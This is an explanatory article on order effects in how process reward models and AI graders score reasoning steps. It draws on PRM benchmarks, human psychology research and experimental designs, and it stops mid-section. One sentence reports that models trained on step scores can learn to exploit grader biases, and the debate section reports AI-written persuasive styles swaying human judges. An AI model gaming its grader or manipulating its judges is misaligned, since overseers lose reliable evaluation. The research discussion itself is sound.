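# Order effects in how process reward models and AI graders score reasoning steps

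## How reasoning steps are scored, and what an order effect is

Language models work through mathematics problems, programs and other long tasks by writing out their reasoning step by step before they give an answer. Developers often have a second model check this work. Some checkers grade only the final answer, which researchers call outcome supervision. In process supervision, the checker scores each step separately, and developers use those scores to pick the best of several solutions, steer a search, or train another model.

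A step's score should depend on whether the step is correct, but it may also shift with the step's place in the solution, the verdicts the checker has already given, or the arrangement of other text in the prompt. An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by the order of the material when that order should make no difference. Most research on step scoring uses mathematics because answers there are easy to check.

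### Why score steps at all

Final answers are easy to check because a program can usually compare them with a key, but this check also accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions with correct final answers and found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). When the final answer is wrong, the check doesn't show which of ten or twenty steps went wrong.

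*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of these two kinds of feedback. Uesato and colleagues trained models at DeepMind on GSM8K in several ways. Error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% for a model that learned from final answers alone and 22.3% for one that imitated human-written solutions. The models differed more in their reasoning. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% from the outcome-trained model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the imitation-trained model, though the human raters disagreed enough for the ranges around these figures to overlap. Uesato and colleagues called the full sequence of written steps, including the one that states the answer, a reasoning trace.

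A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran the comparison on the harder MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, a grader scored them all, and the top-scoring one counted as the answer, a procedure called best-of-N selection. The grader with step-level training picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the grader with outcome-level training and 69.6% for majority vote. The two graders were trained on different data, so the gap is hard to interpret by itself, but step-level training also did better in a smaller experiment on identical data.

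Developers now use step scores to build reasoning models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop in which developers generate step data, train a grader on it, use the grader for selection or training, and collect better data from the result. A systematic bias in the grader can therefore pass into the data used to train later graders. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit such biases without reasoning any better.

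### Two kinds of AI grader

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model that developers have trained to score each step of a solution. In symbols,

r_t = f(s_t | q, s_1, …, s_{t−1}),

where q is the question, s_t the step under judgment and r_t its score. The earlier steps appear in the formula because a line such as "so x = 4" means nothing without them. The later steps do not appear.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as the probability that the step is correct, and notes that other researchers use the same name for an estimate of the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. These two quantities can differ. A true but useless identity is correct but unpromising, while a solution containing a small slip may still reach the right answer if the writer is likely to notice the slip two lines later. The chance of reaching the right answer can also legitimately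 change along a trace, as less of the solution remains to go wrong.

Lightman and colleagues' PRM reads the whole solution in a single pass. After the last token (a word or word fragment) of each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution.

A prompted grader is a general language model instructed to judge steps, with no training for the task. Zheng and colleagues number the paragraphs of a solution from 0 and ask the model to critique them and return the number of the first faulty one, or −1 if it finds none. In one of their examples, the problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model QwQ-32B-Preview approves paragraphs 0 and 1. It then tests paragraph 2's claim that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) on 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and returns 2. When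 it judges paragraph 2, the text it is working from already includes its own approval of the earlier paragraphs.

The term AI grader covers both PRMs and prompted graders. The distinction between them is less clear now that some recent PRMs write a critique before they score. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind by rewarding it only for correct verdicts on the final outcome. This training also improved its verdicts on individual steps.

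### Step labels and benchmarks

A PRM learns what counts as a good step from its training labels. The best-known set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their paper. It contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, which later users often treat as correct, incorrect and neutral. The main text of the paper uses neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, but the labelling instructions use it for correct and reasonable steps that do not advance the solution. Under the instructions, a positive label means that the step is correct and makes progress. For about 95% of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step, so PRM800K has few labels for steps that come after a mistake.

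Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. One is the rollout label, an estimate based on having a model complete the solution several times from the step in question and checking how many completions reach the correct final answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) either used the fraction of correct completions as the label or labeled the step good if at least one completion succeeded. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists automated judging by another model as a further source. Labels from any of these sources can vary with a step's position in the solution, and the pattern can differ between sources.

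ProcessBench and PRMBench test graders. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one at least three experts agreed on the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step, or agreed that there was none. The grader has to identify the first error or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the first error because the correctness of later steps can be debatable. If a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the following lines may obey every rule of algebra and still use a false value. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them, so a grader that approves everything scores zero.

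In 2024, existing PRMs scored between 26.6 and 42.1 on ProcessBench. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, and the best prompted grader, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9. PRMs have since improved. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, the best earlier PRM scores 78.3, about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus as prompted graders (79.4 and 79.3), and their own four-billion-parameter model scores 85.2. The highest score in their table is still o1-mini's 87.9.

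*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) requires a verdict on every step. It has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o add errors to fully correct solutions from PRM800K, then checked a tenth of the results by hand and found that more than 92% of those were correct modifications. The solutions average 13.4 steps, with the first error near step 8 and about two faulty steps in all. Most steps after the first error are therefore labelled as sound, whereas ProcessBench does not score them. Some of the PRMs that Song and colleagues tested approved almost every step. Two were right on about 95% of the sound steps and on an average of 17% of the faulty ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) links this leniency to the training labels, since even a failed solution can consist largely of correct steps and positive labels far outnumber negative ones.

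### When a step's place may rightly matter

Each step in a trace depends on those before it, and a late step may be harder to judge because it draws on more intermediate results. PRMBench counts redundant and circular steps as faults, and a redundant step is a fault only because it repeats what an earlier step established. In ProcessBench, a large proportion of first errors on GSM8K and MATH fall within the first four steps, so even a perfect grader would give different average scores at different positions. A difference in average scores by position is therefore not enough to show bias.

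An order effect is a difference in a step's score that remains when the step's content and correctness are held fixed. When judges score whole items, shuffling the items comes close to holding both fixed. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three AI judges accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance, and the other two judges showed a similar pattern.

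Even with the proposals shuffled, part of the 6.4-point gap may be arithmetic. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a weak one, the remaining proposals are slightly stronger on average. With 30 proposals, this could account for up to 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap, 3.9 to 8.9 points, lies just above that figure, which suggests that the previous verdict also has some effect. The steps of a derivation can't be shuffled in this way, because reordering them would break the derivation.

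### One solution, three questions

For example, a five-step trace for the equation 2(x − 3) + 10 = 16 might have a sign error in step 2, where −6 and +10 should combine to +4. The correct solution is x = 6.

| Step | What the solution does | Follows from the line before? | Everything so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands the bracket: 2x − 6 + 10 = 16 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Combines the constants: 2x − 4 = 16 | No | No |
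| 3 | Adds 4 to both sides: 2x = 20 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Divides by 2: x = 10 | Yes | No |
| 5 | States the answer: 10 | Yes | No |

The last column applies the rule that Uesato and colleagues used for their PRM labels, under which every step after a major mistake is wrong. The PRM800K labelers would have stopped at step 2. In ProcessBench the correct answer would be 1, because steps are numbered from 0. A low score for step 3 is therefore a mistake by one standard and correct by another, so it makes no sense to call it an order effect before choosing a standard.

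To see whether a step's score depends on its position, suppose that someone adds two true but unnecessary lines to the start of the solution, one restating the equation and one naming the unknown. The same sign error now appears at step 4 of seven instead of step 2 of five. A grader that catches it in one version and misses it in the other is responding to something besides correctness, but it is harder to tell whether it is responding to the error's position or to the extra text. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs detect late errors better than early ones, but the errors differed from one position to another.

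*Does it depend on the verdicts given before it?* Suppose the five steps stay the same and only the grader's written verdict on step 2 changes, from incorrect to correct. The right verdict on step 3 is then unchanged under every column of the table, so a grader that now judges step 3 more favorably is being influenced by its own earlier verdict. Fan and colleagues give a somewhat similar example, in which a model rejects one paragraph and then writes, "Since paragraph 1 is wrong, paragraph 2 is also wrong." That inference is valid under the rule in the last column, and the example can't show whether the model would have judged the second paragraph differently without its earlier verdict. The question hardly arises for a PRM that scores all the steps in a single pass, because its earlier scores are never part of its input.

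A step's score may depend on the order of other material in the prompt. The instructions may list the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and a rival solution may appear before or after the one being graded. Neither order affects whether a step such as −6 + 10 = 4 is correct. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) defines position bias among score options as a systematic preference for options at particular places in the list. The evidence so far on the order of rival solutions concerns whole proofs, where the effect can be very large. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct one of two proofs 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialised in theorem proving, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 9.8% with the same swap.

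## Order effects in human memory, surveys and grading

Psychologists and survey researchers measured order effects in people decades before language models graded proofs. They gave the field the basic terms primacy, meaning extra weight on (or better memory for) what came first, and recency, meaning the same for what came last. They also proposed several explanations, which have different implications for graders. If people neglect early material because they have forgotten it, the neglect should disappear when they can reread it. But if early material has changed how they interpret everything after it, rereading may not help.

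### Memory for lists

In a free-recall experiment, people hear a list of words and then write down as many as they can remember, in any order. Bennet Murdock ran the best-known version in 1962 with 103 students from an introductory psychology course, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. Different groups heard lists of 10 to 40 words, with one word every second or every two seconds. Murdock plotted how often people recalled a word against its place in the list. This serial position curve starts high for the first three or four words, drops and stays flat through the middle, and rises steeply over roughly the last eight.

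Glanzer and Cunitz (1966), in *Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall*, tried to separate the two ends of the curve. People heard lists of 15 words and recalled them either immediately or after counting aloud for 10 or 30 seconds, which kept them from rehearsing. Ten seconds of counting removed much of the advantage of the last words and thirty seconds removed all of it, but the advantage of the first words remained. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that the last words come from a short-term store, which counting overwrites, and the first words from a long-term store. A follow-up, *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, supported this account. List length and the meaningfulness of the words affected recall of the early part of the list, while delay affected only the late part.

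Later experiments made the two-store explanation harder to defend. Bjork and Whitten (1974) found that recency survived a distracting task after every word, which should have abolished it if it came only from a short-term store. Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, put 15 seconds of distraction before and after each word of a ten-word list. Primacy appeared only when people recalled the list immediately and in later tests that followed an immediate recall. The shape of Murdock's curve is well established for immediate recall, but its cause is still open to debate.

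Better memory for an item doesn't guarantee that it will carry more weight in a judgment, though the two do seem to be related. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments on persuasion, inference and impressions of people. It notes that recency is usual when people give their judgment soon after the last item, and that it changes to primacy when the interval is long enough. But a teacher marking a written solution can see the whole page, so forgetting can explain only part of how they mark it.

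### First impressions and anchors

Solomon Asch found a primacy effect that is hard to attribute to memory, because his lists had only six words. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Asch read 34 people a list describing someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read another 24 the same list in reverse. Most people in the first group described an able person with some shortcomings. Most in the second described a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. The order also changed how people interpreted the words in the middle of the list. They tended to see "impulsive" as a good quality after "intelligent" and "industrious", and as a bad one after "envious" and "stubborn".

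Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that people fitted the later words to it. On this view, a word's position matters less than how its meaning relates to the words that follow. Another of his experiments supports this explanation, though its results were less clear. It used a list of six mostly favourable traits followed by "evasive". Some people played down the last word or left it out of their impression, while for others it overturned their whole impression so far. A last item that conflicts with the earlier ones can therefore produce either primacy or recency, depending on how the judge handles the conflict.

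Grouping the words also affected impressions. Asch told 52 people that the first three words of the original list described one person and the last three another, then revealed that all six described the same person. Thirty-two reported difficulty in forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard the six words as one description from the start. When 24 people heard both orders one after the other, 14 said that their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds. Because the groups were small and Asch relied heavily on written sketches, these experiments are better evidence that order can change an interpretation than of how often it does.

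Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number or verdict on a later judgment. In the standard demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65.

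A second demonstration in the same paper is closer to grading, since only the order of the material differed. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people carry out the first few multiplications, take the result as a starting point, and adjust upward too little.

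### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, combined anchoring with sequential evidence in a model that predicts when to expect primacy, recency or neither. A person holds a belief S between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a suspect is guilty. Each new item of evidence moves it:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_(k−1) is the belief before item k, which serves as the anchor, and s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of the item. R is the reference point for that evaluation. When people treat each item as counting for or against a claim, s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. The weight w_k depends on the current belief and on the direction of the evidence:

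- for negative evidence, w_k = a · S_(k−1)
- for positive evidence, w_k = b · (1 − S_(k−1))

The constants a and b, between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. Negative evidence has more effect on a strong belief than on a weak one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the larger the anchor (the current belief), the greater the impact of the same disconfirming information. Positive evidence has more effect on a weak belief, which has further to rise.

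Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5, with a = b = 0.5 and R = 0, and sees one item with a value of +0.6 and one with a value of −0.6. If the positive item comes first, its weight is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the belief rises by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to 0.65. The negative item then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, so the belief falls by 0.195 to 0.455. In the reverse order, the belief falls by 0.15 to 0.35 and then rises by 0.195 to 0.545.

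| Order of evidence | Start | After one item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.545 |

The two items would cancel out for an impartial judge. In the model, the later item has more influence, which is a recency effect. The gap of 0.09 is the product of the two effective strengths, (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.6), and does not depend on the starting belief. Stronger conflicting evidence should therefore produce a larger order effect.

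Order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way, because each positive item multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed factor, 1 − b · s(x_k), and the product of these factors is the same in any order. The same holds for negative items and the distance to 0.

These calculations apply to people who revise their belief after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people who judge only once, at the end, to anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for all the rest, so a short series of simple items should produce primacy, as in Asch's lists. With complex items, they expected people to revise as they go even when nobody asks them to, which should produce recency again. In a long series, people become less sensitive to each new item, which pushes the result back toward primacy.

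### How the model fared

Accountants were among the first to test the model, because auditors receive evidence for and against a company's figures piece by piece. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) tested an early version of the model on auditing and found recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items lay further apart in value, as the product formula implies. The effect persisted among participants trained to understand the task.

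Order effects also occur among professional judges. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. One part of each summary pointed to guilt and the other to innocence. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 at the end, and for half of the cases they also gave a rating after the first part. The second part carried more weight in the final ratings, and the study found no clear evidence that the legal professionals were less affected than the people without legal training.

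The extra rating made this worse. People who had rated the incriminating half of a case gave lower final ratings of guilt after the exonerating half than people who had read the first half without rating it. When the exonerating half came first, the extra rating led to higher final ratings of guilt. Participants completed the booklets at home, so nobody could confirm that they had read the two halves in order, but a laboratory follow-up reproduced both results.

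Other studies found the opposite. In research reviewed by Wojciechowski and colleagues, Carlson and Russo (2001) found that jurors who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted later evidence as agreeing with it. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that the more often people gave intermediate judgments about a suspect, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. An early verdict can therefore anchor a person's belief, or serve as a point of comparison that makes contrary evidence look stronger. The belief-adjustment model accounts for only the second effect.

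Some of the effects are also small or fragile. In McKenzie and colleagues' (2002) experiment, mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence, and at 0.75 in the opposite order. Family doctors showed recency in a diagnosis task in 1998, but a study twenty years later that used a different format for the material found no order effect. Pennington and Hastie (1992) argued against any general rule of primacy or recency in trials. They found that jurors reached more confident decisions when the evidence came in the order of a story. This result makes it harder to apply the trial research to mathematics, where the steps already come in a natural order.

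Averages can also hide large differences between people. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) used a task with an exact right answer. Participants guessed which of two states was true from four signals, each correct with a known probability, usually 60% or 80%, and reported their belief after every signal. In the sequences that tested order, three signals agreed and one conflicted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the same final belief wherever the conflicting signal comes. Most participants showed almost no order effect. A quarter to a third reacted far too strongly when the conflicting signal came last, effectively giving it more weight than the other three combined, and their final beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower.

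Sarnoff also tested the assumption, common to the belief-adjustment model and many others, that a person's current belief summarises everything they have seen. If so, someone at 70% should respond to a new signal in the same way whether they reached 70% through their own earlier updating or were given it by the experimenter. Participants generally did not. Beliefs they had built up signal by signal became more extreme, by up to 15 points. The model predicts the direction of the effect fairly well when people judge short, mixed sequences item by item, but it describes most individuals' behaviour poorly and leaves out whatever they retain from the sequence besides their latest estimate.

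### Surveys

Researchers can test for order effects in surveys by randomising the order and seeing whether the answers change, even though a survey question, unlike a line of algebra, has no correct answer. Response-order effects come from the order of the options within a question. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) studied a question in an American national survey that asked people to choose the three most desirable qualities for a child from a printed list of thirteen. Some respondents saw the list in reverse order, and qualities were chosen more often when they appeared near the top than when they appeared near the bottom.

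Krosnick and Alwin proposed that many people stop at the first acceptable answer they find. When people read a list, they consider the early options first and with a fresh mind, so they favor those options (primacy). When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people have little time to think about the early ones before the next arrives, and they still have the last ones in mind when they answer, so they should favor the last options (recency).

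In a question-order effect, an earlier question shifts the answer to a later one, either toward the earlier material (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, described well-known examples of both. In 1948, 37% of Americans said, when asked this question first, that the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among those who had just answered whether the Soviet Union should do the same for American reporters. Many people felt bound to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. In a 1980 repeat, the figures were 55% and 75%.

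One example of a contrast effect comes from survey questions about abortion. About 61% of respondents would allow a legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children, but only 48% would when the question came right after one about a serious defect in the baby. The defect may have made not wanting more children seem a weaker reason by comparison.

Assimilation also occurs with ordinary rating scales. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, some 1,350 people answered questions about their exposure to a risk and their susceptibility to it. Susceptibility ratings averaged 3.47 when those questions came first and 3.26 when they followed the exposure questions, which had a lower average of 2.83. The two sets of answers also became more closely related. The effect was real but tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in the answers, and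 the exposure ratings did not change significantly.

Psychologists often explain the difference between the two directions by how people group the material. If people treat the earlier item as part of what they are judging, their judgment shifts toward it. If they treat it as a separate case, they compare the new item against it. This explanation fits many experiments, but it is often easier to apply once the result is known. The AI judges of research proposals described earlier accepted more proposals after a rejection than after an acceptance, which is in the direction of contrast.

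### Marking one piece of work after another

Contest juries give some of the best natural evidence on serial judgment, because many contests draw the order of performance by lot. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) examined whether order effects depend on when judges score. In an end-of-sequence procedure, juries score everyone after the last performance. If they rely on memory, their scores might favor the first and last performers, as in a serial position curve. In a step-by-step procedure, juries score each performance as soon as it ends, so memory should matter less.

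Bruine de Bruin compared the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries voted at the end, with international figure skating, where judges scored each skater in turn. Scores tended to rise with later positions in both, and a 2006 follow-up study found the same advantage for late skaters. Glejser and Heyndels (2001) also found an advantage for later performers in the Queen Elisabeth music competition in Belgium. The rise in scores is evidence against a simple memory explanation, even for Eurovision, where memory was most likely to affect the votes.

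Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, offer another explanation. A judge has to learn how to translate performances into scores, and can't know at the start how good later performances will be. While still learning, the judge avoids the ends of the scale, and so scores an excellent early performance too low and a poor one too high. Unkelbach and Memmert note that gymnastics coaches exploit this by sending out their best performer last. If this explanation is right, early scores will bunch in the middle of the scale, and average scores will rise only if most of the performers are good.

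Teachers show the opposite trend. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed marks from a large American public university that used Canvas, a system for submitting and grading coursework. Graders gave lower scores and more negative, less polite comments to work they reached later. The analysis compared submissions for the same assignment and grader, and controlled for the students' earlier grades and other characteristics.

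Canvas listed submissions by surname by default, so the disadvantage of being graded late fell on students with surnames late in the alphabet. When graders followed that order, students whose surnames began with A were graded eighth on average, and those whose surnames began with Z were graded fortieth. Some graders worked from Z to A instead, and their grading disadvantaged students at the start of the alphabet. This reversal is good evidence that the grading order, rather than something about the students, caused the disadvantage.

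Georgetown University's *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading* reports a difference of 3 to 4 points out of 100 between work graded early and work graded late. Fox 32 Chicago's *Study finds lower grades given to students with surnames later* reports a smaller effect for surnames. Students with initials from A to E gained about 0.3 points, and those late in the alphabet lost about 0.3. KQED reported that in May 2024 Canvas gave instructors an option to grade in random order. Random order spreads the disadvantage fairly across students over many assignments, but each mark still depends just as much on when the work is graded.

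It is harder to tell whether the late marks were less accurate or only less generous. Pei and colleagues argue that quality fell, citing more frequent student complaints about grades that came late in the sequence. However, lower marks would also cause more complaints, even if the grader's discrimination (how well they separate good work from bad) were unchanged. Discrimination can change independently of strictness (how readily a grader marks something down), and complaints are a rough measure of both.

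Late singers and skaters do better, even though tired graders might lose patience and judges might feel they should hold back after being generous several times in a row. The tasks differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. For example, a jury looks for something outstanding, while a teacher marking a problem set mostly looks for faults. Human graders show no single pattern for late items that AI graders could be expected to follow.

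### People judging debates between AI systems

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges on text that language models had written. Each of 369 participants read one debate about a detective story. In six alternating speeches, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants had to read all six speeches before choosing. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

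The first speaker won 63% of the verdicts in one set of debates and 59% in the other. This looks like strong primacy, and it is more striking because the second speaker had the last word. The belief-adjustment model would probably have predicted recency, because people had to read a lot of complicated material.

But the design can't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the story. There were only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first. The culprit's accuser opened in two of them and the innocent suspect's accuser opened in the other two. If those last two stories happened to make the innocent suspect look guiltier, the result would be the same with no order effect. Running each story in both speaking orders (counterbalancing) would have separated the two effects. Liu and colleagues also had not planned to test speaking order.

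The experiment did include a planned test of anchoring, in which one side's speeches used a style meant to exploit it. This moved verdicts toward that side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so there may be no effect. Across all four persuasive styles that Liu and colleagues tried, the shift was 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The way AI reasoning is presented can evidently influence the people who judge it, but the 22-point difference by speaking order needs a better test.

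### Predictions for a grader that reads steps in order

None of this research measured how an AI grader scores the steps of a derivation. The right-hand column below lists predictions that follow only if the grader resembles people in the relevant respect.

| Finding in people | Prediction for an AI grader |
|---|---|
| Serial position curve | It catches conflicts with the opening or with recent lines more often than conflicts with the middle of the trace. |
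| Asch's first impressions | It reads an ambiguous step more kindly after a clean opening, with less difference for plain arithmetic. |
| Anchoring | A score or verdict that appears early in the prompt pulls later scores toward it. |
| Belief adjustment after each item | The same error lowers a running judgment of the solution more when it comes late. |
| Belief adjustment at the end | In a short, simple trace, the opening steps have the most influence on a single overall verdict. |
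| Response order in surveys | Reversing "correct" and "incorrect" in the instructions changes how often it chooses each. |
| Assimilation and contrast | A sound step scores lower after a faulty one in the same trace, while a separate solution scores higher after a poor one. |
| Contest juries | Early scores in a batch avoid the ends of the scale. |
| Canvas grading | Later solutions in a long batch receive lower scores. |
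| Debate verdicts | The solution that comes first in a pair wins more often. |

The belief-adjustment model can predict a large order effect. For a solution with four sound steps worth +0.6 each and one error worth −0.6, and the same starting belief and constants as before, the final belief in the solution is 0.84 if the error comes first and 0.62 if it comes last. The error makes the derivation unsound in either place, so a grader that behaved like this would be far too lenient toward early mistakes. The prediction applies to a grader that keeps revising an overall judgment, and applies less to a process reward model that estimates the correctness of each step separately.

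Some of the other predictions rest on causes that may not apply to an AI grader. A language model doesn't get tired as a teacher does after forty assignments, and if each solution arrives in a fresh prompt, the earlier ones can't affect its score. The survey research is ambiguous when applied to a model. A list of options in a prompt is written text, which suggests primacy, but a model that reads from left to right can't reprocess an early option in light of a later one, so in some ways it is more like a person hearing the list. The memory findings transfer least directly, since the earlier steps usually remain in the model's input while it scores the current one.

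## Measuring order effects when steps cannot be shuffled

Researchers can shuffle word lists, survey questions or the order in which figure skaters perform to see whether order affects people's judgments, but most rearrangements of a derivation make no sense. Tests of AI graders on reasoning steps therefore rely on indirect methods, each of which leaves some other explanation open.

### Designs for items that can change places

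The simplest design puts the items in a new random order for each judge. Over many judges, every item appears early about as often as late, so a difference between early and late scores can't come from the items. A split-ballot survey instead uses two fixed versions of the questionnaire. Researchers randomly assign half the respondents to each version and compare the answers.

An AB/BA design shows a pair of items to half the judges with A first and to the other half with B first. A single language model can judge both orders, in separate prompts, with no memory of the other. *MM-OPERA* (2025) swapped the order of two answers in the prompt of a judge that scores reasoning and found no systematic advantage for either position.

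Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so larger experiments need a planned selection of orders. A Latin square uses only as many orders as there are items, and each item appears in each position exactly once. For four items, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC form a Latin square. This square balances position but not which item follows which, because B comes straight after A in three of the orders and A comes last in the fourth. If the judgment of A carries over to the next item, the effect always falls on B.

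In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published squares that balance carry-over as well. One for four items is:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each item still appears once in each position and now follows every other item exactly once. For an odd number of items, Williams's method uses two squares. The design balances only carry-over from the item immediately before, so it would not balance the effect of an early verdict on everything after it.

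All these designs assume that items are exchangeable, meaning that moving an item changes its position and neighbours but not its meaning or correctness. For example, a skater's programme is the same whether it is performed third or tenth.

### How many orders a derivation allows

Suppose a problem gives x + 1 = 4 and asks for x² + 2x. Step 1 finds x = 3, step 2 computes x² = 9, step 3 computes 2x = 6, step 4 adds them to get 15, and step 5 states the answer. Steps 2 and 3 depend on step 1, step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3, and step 5 depends on step 4. Of the 120 ways to arrange the five steps, only two are valid, the original and the one that swaps steps 2 and 3. In the other 118, at least one step uses a result from a later step, and a grader may be right to mark it down.

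Mathematicians call this structure a partial order, in which some steps must come before others and the rest can go in any order. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) represents a formal proof as a graph whose arrows run from each inference to those that use it. The proof can be written in any sequence that puts each inference before the ones that use it.

In formal settings, a computer can find which neighbouring steps can be swapped. In *From Reasoning Strings to Partial Orders*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of neighbouring operations from logic puzzles, algorithms and proofs in the Lean proof checker, and ran each pair in both orders. They treated two operations as swappable if the checker accepted both orders and both led to the same state. Each task had four operations, and 12 of the 24 possible orders were valid, as happens when the only constraint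 is that one particular operation must come before another. Derivations like the one above are far more constrained.

Xie and colleagues used these swaps to train models that solve problems. No published study seems to have used them to test a grader, although that would be the closest thing to a true shuffle, since swaps keep every line and every correct verdict the same. But a swap usually moves a step only a short way, and in the example three of the five steps can't move at all. A swap also changes the distance between a step and the lines it relies on, so a change in score might reflect that distance.

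The premises of a single step are easier to rearrange than the steps themselves. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) describes a verifier that receives a conclusion and its premises, which are shuffled at random. This addresses order within the step but not the step's position in the solution.

### Substitutes for shuffling

The other methods change a step's surroundings, or compare different steps and try to adjust for the differences.

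| Method | What it holds fixed | What it leaves mixed with position |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping independent steps | Every line and its correctness | Distance from the lines a step relies on |
| Planting an error at different depths | The way of making the error | The content and difficulty of the altered step |
| Adding neutral lines before a step | The step and its premises | The amount of text to read |
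| Reading the trace in reverse | The wording of every step | The direction of the argument |
| Cutting the trace after a step | The step and everything before it | The loss of evidence from later steps |
| Regression on position | Nothing, but it adjusts for measured differences | Every unmeasured difference |

### Planting errors

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted errors in 450 solutions from PRM800K whose steps had all received positive labels. In each solution they picked one step at random, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and had a language model rewrite it so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. They gave three AI judges the altered step and the steps before it, and asked whether it followed. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught errors more often at later positions, while DeepSeek-V3.1's detection rate stayed roughly flat.

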